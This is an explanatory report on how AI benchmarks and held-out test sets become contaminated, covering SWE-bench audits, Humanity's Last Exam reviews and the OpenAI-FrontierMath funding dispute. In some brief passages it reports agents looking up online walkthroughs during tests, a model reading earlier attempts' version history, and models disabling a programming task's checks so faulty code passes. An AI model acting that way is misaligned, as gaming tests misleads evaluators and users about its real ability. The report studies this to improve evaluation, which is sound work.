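# Contamination and co-design in AI benchmarks and held-out test sets

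## What a held-out test is for and how it becomes contaminated

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Every item needs a grader to mark the answer. The grader can be a stored answer to match, a program that runs the system's code and checks the output, or a second AI model that marks an essay against a list of criteria. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, add that a set counts as a benchmark only once a research community adopts it as a common yardstick. Much of the trouble starts with adoption, because many people then use the same items for years.

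Current AI systems learn from examples. The organisation that trains a system, its developer, supplies these examples as training data, which for a language model runs to trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. A system can do well on an example from its training data simply by remembering it, so the data is split into a training set and a held-out test set that nobody trains on. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the rule as anything goes on the training set, and models compete on the test set. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a page for students, explains that if a system only ever faced cases from its training data, some form of lookup would work as well.

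In the textbook case, one person holds both the training data and the test data and can check that they do not overlap. With a large language model, the developer gathers the training data from the web, someone else writes the test, and neither can easily inspect the other's data. Some evaluators (the people or organisations that run a test and report the result) respond by keeping the test private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, now offers developers voluntary testing on unseen data in a closed environment, partly to reduce the risk of contamination (NIST, 2026).

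A hospital or an employer wants to know how well a system will answer new questions, not just the ones in the test. Evaluators therefore treat the test items as a sample, and the score as an estimate of how often the system would be right on similar items it has never met. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the test's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The two differ a little by chance. If a system would solve 60% of all such items, its score on a random 500 of them has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The difference can be much larger if the sample is unrepresentative. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two systems, A and B, that each solve half of all tasks of some kind. On a test made only of tasks that A solves and B fails, A scores 100%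 and B scores zero, though they are equally able.

Contamination occurs when information about the test items reaches the system by any route, before or during the test, and changes its score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) illustrate this in *Benchmark Contamination* with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. An examiner could not tell them apart from their marks alone. If a system has seen an item but gained nothing from it, because it retained nothing or would have solved the item anyway, the score is still sound.

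Angulo and colleagues also argue that whether prior access does harm depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a system has read a country's published court judgments. If the test is meant to measure knowledge of case law, reading them is just studying. But if the evaluator presents the same test as a measure of reasoning about unfamiliar disputes, the score doesn't measure what the evaluator says it does, because the system can recall the outcomes.

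### The routes

The simplest way a test becomes contaminated is by being copied into the training data. A benchmark's creators post the items and answers in a public repository, a program that collects web pages for training downloads the files, and the system trains on the test. A developer who excludes the original files may still collect a copy from elsewhere. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people soon repost new benchmarks in other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets.

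Test items can also reach the training data in reworded form. For example, a teacher's blog might work through one of the benchmark's geometry problems in Portuguese, with a ladder in place of the original ramp. A filter that looks for matching text would miss the page because no sentence matches the test file, even though the page contains both the method and the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of items as contamination, just like exact copies. It also lists developers who deliberately put benchmark items into training to climb the rankings.

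Sometimes the answer was public before the benchmark existed. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private test in clinical genomics built from published case reports. The test items never leak, but the case reports are already in the web text that developers train on, so the system can recall which finding went with which patient. A similar problem arises when an item asks for a prediction from old evidence, such as which gene causes a disease, and the system's training data includes the later announcement of the discovery.

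Tuning a system in response to its test scores carries information from the test into the system, even if nobody reads a single item. The Cambridge page gives the example of a researcher whose method gets 64% on 100 test items, against 68% for a rival method. The researcher changes a setting, tests again, and after eight experiments reports 77%. Yet both methods may have a true accuracy of 70%. If so, the new settings only changed which guesses happened to be right, and the researcher reported the luckiest result. Evaluators make this mistake as well as developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body that joins nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to adjust their prompts on one set of items and report results on another. It calls failure to do so "one of the most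 common and consequential mistakes" in such work.

Finally, a system may find the answer while it is taking the test, especially if it is an AI agent, which acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of their own past tests and found that some models had looked up online walkthroughs of the hacking puzzles they were supposed to solve. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Search results can also give partial help. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes results that reveal only the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages that give the question's context, and pages that give the question with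 its answer.

Hamin and Edelman distinguish contamination from another kind of cheating, in which some models disabled the checks in a programming task so that faulty code would pass. Angulo and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the system's knowledge of the answer changed, or only how the scorer treated an answer that was already fixed. Disabling the checks changes only the scoring, so it counts as gaming the grader, and the remedy is a better grader.

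Keeping test items private prevents copying, paraphrase and translation, because all three require someone to have seen the items. Angulo and colleagues argue that it prevents no other kind of contamination, and the examples support them. The genomics test was private throughout, and the researcher with the eight experiments never needed to look at an item. Angulo and colleagues also count as contamination, though the word fits less well, cases where the items are new but follow a pattern so common in training data that the system can answer from the pattern. When the names and numbers in such a word problem are changed, models that scored well often fail. No information about any particular item has reached the system, but these cases still matter to anyone who publishes practice material, because its purpose is to make a pattern familiar.

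### Exhaustion, saturation and faulty items

People often call other problems with tests contamination too. The closest to it is exhaustion, the gradual effect on a hidden test set of developers tuning their systems in response to scores. One researcher's eight attempts spoil one result, but when hundreds of teams test against the same set for two years and each keeps whatever scored well, the quirks of those particular items begin to shape the systems, even though every item may still be secret. A new system whose developer didn't use the earlier scores could still get a fair score on an exhausted set, but it would then look worse than it should beside competitors with inflated scores.

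Saturation means that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits once widely used to test new methods, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). Such a score can reflect real ability. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that saturation of a valid test means the task is solved. They found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and saw no sign that keeping a test set private did much to prevent it. Only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to settle the matter, but the finding is what one would expect if real improvement saturates tests just as leaks do.

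Faulty test items are common. They have a wrong answer in the key, an ambiguous question, or a grader that rejects good answers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated audit of 168 benchmarks that found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. These faults usually lower scores, whereas contamination raises them. Anthropic's engineers describe a test on which their model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Among other faults, the graders marked "96.12" wrong because the key read "96.124991…". After the engineers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

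Faulty items can also expose contamination. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a flawless solver scores 95%, and a system that scores 99% must have learned some of the key's mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a similar pattern in a reward model, a model that judges other models' answers. It agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel could not tell from its responses whether it had trained on leaked items or its makers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

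### What a leak does to a score

Suppose 100 of a test's 500 items have leaked. A system solves 60% of items of this kind when it hasn't seen them, but 90% of the leaked ones. It gets 240 of the 400 clean items and 90 of the 100 leaked items right, so it scores 330 out of 500, or 66%. Without the leak, it would have solved 30 fewer items and scored 60%, so the leak raised its score by 6 percentage points.

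In general, let *p* be the true solve rate, *f* the share of items that leaked, and *g* the gain per leaked item, meaning the solve rate on leaked items minus *p*. Then

score = *p* + *f* × *g*

and the error is just *f* × *g*. In the example that is 0.2 × 30 points. For a system that truly solves 60%, the gain cannot exceed 40 points, which is what it gets if it remembers every leaked answer. The reported scores then run as follows:

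| Share of items leaked | Gain of 10 points per leaked item | Gain of 30 points | Gain of 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60.5% | 61.5% | 62% |
| 20% | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| 50% | 65% | 75% | 80% |

If half the test leaks and the model gains 10 points on the leaked items, its overall score rises by 5 points. If only a fifth leaks but the gain is 30 points, the score rises by 6. Knowing how many items leaked is therefore not enough to tell how wrong the score is. A longer test reduces the error from luck, but not the error from leaks. With 5,000 items, the error from luck shrinks to about 0.7 points, but if a fifth of the items have leaked with the same 30-point gain, the score is still 6 points too high, and the evaluator is more confident in it.

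Contamination distorts comparisons between systems more than it distorts single scores. Suppose a second system can solve 63% of such items and has seen none of them before. It scores 63%, the first system scores 66%, and a buyer who goes by the ranking picks the worse one. The order reverses whenever contamination raises the weaker system's score, relative to the stronger one's, by more than the true difference in ability, which is often small near the top of a ranking.

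The problem partly goes away if every developer trains on much the same web pages. If both systems have seen the same 100 items and both solve 90% of them, the weaker system scores 66% and the better one 68.4%, so the order is right but the gap narrows from 3 points to 2.4. But the same exposure may not help both systems equally. If the better system solves only 70% of the leaked items, it scores 64.4% and falls behind again. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained two models on the same private answers to database tasks, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points in one and 10.7 in the other.

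### The order of the work

An evaluator sees only the 66%, not the quantities behind it. Most of the work on a held-out test goes into keeping the leaked share small. Someone has to write the items from sources that do not already reveal the answers, and decide how much developers may help. Developers know the most about their systems, but they also have the most to gain from seeing the items. They need practice material too, so the evaluator has to choose what to publish without revealing the official test. The evaluator then has to protect the unpublished items in storage and during testing, when they may have to pass through a developer's servers.

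Once results come in, the evaluator checks the system for signs of a leak and estimates how any leak affected the score. Even a set that never leaks becomes less useful with repeated use, so someone must limit access to it and decide when to replace it. Outsiders can observe almost none of this, so they depend on evidence from others: hardware attestation of which software ran, records of what a developer trained on, and signed statements about who paid for the test and who saw the items.

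## Writing and sourcing the items

The builder of a held-out test can take items from public material, commission them from experts, or generate them with an AI model. This choice largely determines what the test costs and how likely it is that systems have already been exposed to the answers. After writing a grader for each item, most builders discard the items that are easy for existing systems and ask people to check the rest.

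### Items from public material

Public material is easy to collect, and it often records real work. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, all of them already resolved by the projects' own programmers. Programmers on such projects fix a bug by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually comes with tests to show that it works. Each report and its fix became one task. A system gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change. The grader then runs two sets of tests hidden from the system. One set fails on the old code and passes with the original fix, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The system's change has to pass both.

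SWE-bench took its questions, reference solutions and graders from existing software projects, so a program could collect thousands of them. But nobody had written them for an exam. In one task, the bug report describes a setting that has no effect, but the hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in an exact wording. The project's programmers had settled that wording in a discussion that the system being tested cannot read.

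*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how OpenAI and the benchmark's creators tried to remove such tasks. A team of 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to drop it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

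Developers went on to quote SWE-bench Verified scores whenever they released a new model. By early 2026, though, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, although every one had passed the screening in 2024.

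In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required some detail of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. One task is to add type hints to the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that doesn't appear in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error.

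In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task had not asked for. For example, one pull request to sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three separate bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task based on it describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, and models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

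OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. If passing those 82 required inside knowledge, a system without it could score at most about 84%. The best systems were already at 80.9%.

OpenAI's newer model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of these comes from the web framework Django, and its tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

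OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task, GPT-5 had the identifier, description, reference solution and tests. It had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the other model, and could change its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the other model revealed at each turn. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself, and people then reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published.

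All three models reproduced material from the benchmark. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the reference fix, including the exact condition that the programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the corrected pattern for checking usernames. These examples show that all three models had been trained on some of the benchmark. OpenAI did not publish a count of affected tasks, so the probing does not show how many points the models gained from that training.

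Flawed tasks increase the benefit of this kind of exposure. A strong system would probably solve a fair task anyway, so it gains little from having seen the fix. The pylint task requires it to guess a function's name, so it would almost certainly fail without having seen the fix and almost certainly succeed after seeing it. Suppose 418 of the 500 tasks are fair and 82 are flawed, and a system solves 95% of the fair ones and none of the flawed ones, for a score of about 79%. Memorising every fix would let it solve 21 more fair tasks and all 82 flawed ones, so about four-fifths of the gain would come from the flawed tasks. As systems get better at the fair tasks, further rises in score depend more on exposure. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

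OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks from public and private code repositories. Similar probing had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In a parallel review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

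Many of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements. Other tests were too lax and passed incomplete fixes, which inflates scores. Even on the lower count, 27.4% of the tasks are broken, so a system that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must have passed at least a quarter of the broken ones. Lax tests explain only part of this, since the agents found them in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers named them as the most common fault in 9.4%. A system could pass the other broken tasks by inferring the missing requirement from nearby code, by luck, or by having seen the fix.

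Benchmarks can use public questions that nobody has answered yet. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 from a public collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. When the benchmark appeared, there were no solutions to leak. The drawback is that the test is too hard to distinguish between most systems. GPT-6 Astra scored only 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Each problem also loses its protection against contamination as soon as someone publishes a solution.

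### Items from experts

New items from experts cost much more. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). They also offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed. The prizes average $200 per question in the final set, but this figure leaves out much of the labour because most of the questions won no prize.

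Privately written items are not already on the web, so OpenAI recommends private authorship. It gives the example of GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. Experts in each field write the GDPval tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI describes the approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

A privately written item can still have a public answer. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, which the research organisation Epoch AI runs and OpenAI funded. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved. A preliminary analysis suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

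Expert authors also make mistakes. Mathematicians had written and vetted every FrontierMath problem, yet in June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and says that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. Few people outside the project could see the problems and report errors, whereas SWE-bench tasks were open to anyone. A private test therefore needs reviewers from outside the team that wrote it, who work under confidentiality and solve the problems before seeing the answer key.

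### Items written by models

A model can write thousands of items for the price of the computing time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that updating a benchmark by hand is slow and expensive but probably gives better items, and that researchers have questioned the validity of items that models write.

The answer key is the weak point when the same model writes both the questions and the answers. The key is only as reliable as the model, and it is least reliable on the hard questions needed to test strong systems. A related system may also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the key and be marked correct. The items may also follow patterns that are common in training data, which would make them easier for other systems.

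An answer key is more reliable when something other than the model determines the answers. For 18 of the 68 Erdős problems, Epoch AI used AI to translate the conjecture into Lean. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the translated statement matches the original conjecture, and Epoch AI warns that there may be errors.

### Writing the grader

The grading method limits which questions a benchmark can include. Phan and colleagues wanted to grade Humanity's Last Exam automatically, so they accepted only multiple-choice questions and questions with a short, exact answer, and excluded those that asked for proofs or explanations. A model, o3-mini, checks each answer against the key and can accept a fraction where the key has a decimal. To allow automatic grading, FrontierMath has the system submit a small program that returns the answer as a number or a mathematical expression.

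A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. When a model got a draft question right this way, Phan and colleagues encouraged the question's writer to change it, for example by adding answer options. Human graders such as GDPval's can judge the whole piece of work, but the benchmark's builder has to pay them again for every system tested.

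The problems that both SWE-bench audits found came from grading with tests that programmers had written to check the particular change in a pull request. A grader has to accept every correct change and reject every incorrect one. Before testing any system, the builder of a coding benchmark can have several programmers who have not seen the reference solution write their own from the task description alone. If a sound solution fails, the tests are too narrow or too wide, or the description leaves something out. The builder can then remove part of a correct solution and confirm that it fails the tests.

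### Filtering against existing models

Builders who want a hard test often try candidate items on existing models and discard the ones that the models solve. This is unfair to the models used for filtering. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidate items, including 45 that both solve. If the builder keeps only the 40 items that A failed, A scores 0% on the resulting test. B solves 15 of the 40 and scores 37.5%, although the two models did equally well on the original 100.

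Phan and colleagues tested candidate questions for Humanity's Last Exam on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. They kept an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, but allowed one correct model on a multiple-choice question because it could have been a lucky guess. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

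A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) describes the resulting collection as a probe of what today's systems cannot do. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design" and small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The four main filter models scored between 2.7% and 8%, rather than zero, because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. The model o3-mini, which was not used in the filtering, scored 13.4% on the questions without images. It was also newer, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from the filter.

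Filtering can also disadvantage models related to the one used as the filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing test sets against each of 18 language models. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter did much worse. Filtering also tended to keep items whose answers human annotators had disagreed on.

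Items with a wrong key survive a filter too, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and the filter model solves 90% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 34%.

A builder can reduce the unfairness by filtering with a large panel of models and a majority rule, since one model's vote then matters only when the others are almost evenly split. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured this with stored results from the coding benchmark BigCodeBench. A model on a panel of eight scored 4.07 points lower than it did when an outside model replaced it, while on a panel of 96 the difference was 0.39 points. Li also tested models on the same tasks in a different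 prompt format, so that the scored answers were not the ones used for filtering, and the difference for a panel of eight fell to 1.24 points. When four of the eight panel members came from one model family, other models in that family scored about 0.66 points lower, even though they were not on the panel.

Li looked for the same effect in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU. Its builders had removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and half of the panel came from Meta's Llama 2 family. On the original questions that remained, five of the panel models scored 1.68 points lower than comparable models outside the panel, and Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower. A later human review had also removed questions, so the panel may not account for the whole difference. Among models that scored clearly above guessing, only 7 of 595 pairs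 changed order, no more than would be expected by chance. The filter seems to have mattered mainly for Llama 2 models and models built on them.

Li recommends that builders name the panel models and their families, publish the filtering rule, and keep the results for each item. Anyone who then compares systems on the benchmark should report the panel members' results separately. Private tests have another problem, because running candidate items through a commercial model usually sends them to its developer's servers before the test is finished.

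### Review

The number of faults reviewers find depends on what the builder asks them to do. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for research, later examined the exam's biology and chemistry questions. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature, The Decoder reported.

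Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18%. The figure would be 25% if one expert's dissent were enough to count a question as faulty and the question's author had no chance to reply. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public set. They note that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders cannot easily check in the literature. That may explain some of the disagreement, but evaluators who cannot confirm an answer have little basis for marking a system wrong.

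In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with the help of experts and models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some revisions only repaired notation, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they used models' answers to help find suspect questions. Human experts made the final decisions, but this method is more likely to catch errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them.

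The same bias affected the 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. Its auditors looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, which rarely include tasks with overly lax tests. OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro covered every task's instructions and tests as well as the models' attempts, and the results included lax tests. A reviewer with limited time should therefore read some items that systems passed as well as some they failed.

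Models now make reviews of this kind much cheaper, but people still find faults that the models miss. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers judged more tasks broken than the agents did. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and the figure reached 42% by the end of the human review.

Ordinary testing also turns up mistakes. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the team found problems with two items while testing GPT-5.2 and had to give several models credit for solutions it had not counted. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should look for flawed items systematically, by comparing many systems' results on each question instead of only their total scores. For example, if weak systems pass an item more often than strong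 ones, the answer key is probably wrong. The builder of a private test can run this check without showing the items to anyone.

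## Letting developers take part in building the benchmark

Co-design means building a benchmark jointly with a developer whose systems it will test. Expert-written items are expensive, and the companies most willing to pay for them are often these developers. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath and helped curate SWE-bench Verified. Different forms of co-design give the developer different information or powers, but all of them can affect a score even if the developer never trains on the items.

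| What the developer does | What it learns | How this can affect scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the work | The subject and the timetable | It can start work on the subject before competitors know about the test |
| Owns the items | Whatever the contract lets it see | It can keep competitors and outside auditors from seeing them |
| Advises on format and difficulty | How the evaluator will ask and grade | It can favour formats that its systems handle well |
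| Supplies its model's outputs for grading | Which answers the evaluator marked wrong, if it gets them back | It can choose the settings, or submit the best of several runs |
| Sees the items | The topics and the methods they call for | It can direct research and training towards those topics |
| Sees the answers | Its own score, whenever it likes | It can compare versions of a model and release the one that does best |
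| Approves publication | The results before anyone else | It can hold back low scores |

Suppose a field has 50 topics and a test covers ten of them. A developer that has read the test items buys training material on those ten topics, and its system's score rises from 30% to 50%. Across all 50 topics, the system's solve rate rises only from 30% to 34%, so the score exaggerates how much the system has learned.

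A developer that has the answers can score every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and every experimental change, and keep whatever does best. Without the answers, it has to wait for the evaluator, who may test only finished models. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* suggests that worked solutions to hard problems could also help developers check the accuracy of a process reward model, a second model trained to judge each step of a system's reasoning. The post does not claim that OpenAI did this.

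### The FrontierMath agreement

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

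More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, for roughly $300 to $1,000 each. They signed agreements to keep their work confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use it, according to an online post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI did not agree until shortly before it announced its model o3 on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers still did not know that OpenAI had the problems and the answers.

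They found out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained online that contributors had known nothing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Besiroglu also mentioned a hold-out set, unseen by OpenAI, that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that the team was still developing that set and could not vouch for the o3 result before using it. Later that month Epoch AI confirmed that it was still finalising the set, which would contain 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

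Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to disclose the partnership, particularly to the mathematicians. The contract only partly explains the silence, because Epoch AI says it was always free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, yet many of them did not know.

The critics were mostly concerned with how OpenAI might have used its access. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the industry's claims, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly, for example by generating new training data from it. When *Fortune* published Meyer's article, OpenAI had not yet answered the magazine's question about whether it had used its access in training o3.

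In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer criticized the hold-out set itself. He argued that if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could pay others to solve them too, or pay the original writers for their solutions. Competitors could not do this because they could not see the problems. Glazer thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. Romer replied that in a winner-take-all market, a lie only has to last until the company has an unbeatable lead.

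Romer was probably right about the cost of solving the problems. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so OpenAI could easily have afforded solutions to 50 of them. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. Epoch AI did test the released model in April 2025, although OpenAI had already seen the problems.

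### What the results show about misuse

The released o3 scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the problem set had changed since then. OpenAI ran its tests without Epoch AI, on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may also have given the model more computing time or better supporting software.

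The lower score is some evidence against memorisation. OpenAI's figure corresponds to about 45 of the 180 problems. If the released model had memorised those 45 answers, and all 45 problems were still in the larger set, it would have scored about 15% from those alone. But the released model was a different version from the one OpenAI tested in December, so its score is only weak evidence about whether the earlier one had memorised answers.

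Epoch AI can also compare results on problems that OpenAI has with results on those it lacks. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237. The model solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. In Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI commissioned later, OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. The model solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of those that OpenAI had. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. In an earlier test, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were withheld from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

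These comparisons could miss a sizeable advantage. In Tiers 1–3, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 points in either direction, so the 10-point gap may be luck or may reflect some use of the solutions. OpenAI also had all 290 problem statements, so this comparison cannot detect any benefit from reading them. The Tier 4 comparison can detect such a benefit and shows no sign of one, but the 20 withheld problems may have been easier, which could hide it.

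In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the tier after Epoch AI's revision that June. Epoch AI still says OpenAI has exclusive access to only a subset of the benchmark. If the 41 include problems that OpenAI has not seen, the model solved all or all but one of the unseen ones, so access to the others cannot account for much of its score.

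There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, said publicly that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Outsiders cannot confirm this. If a team looked at its FrontierMath score when choosing between two checkpoints, the effect might be only a point or two, far too small to detect by comparing scores on 237 problems with scores on 53.

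### The case for co-design

The obvious argument for working with developers is that they can help pay for the benchmark. At $300 to $1,000 per problem, writers' fees for 300 problems come to between $90,000 and $300,000, and Epoch AI also has to pay reviewers and staff. Other funding exists. A participant in an online discussion of the affair mentioned a $9 million grant fund from the trading firm XTX for benchmarks of this kind, but it may not have been available when Epoch AI was looking for funders.

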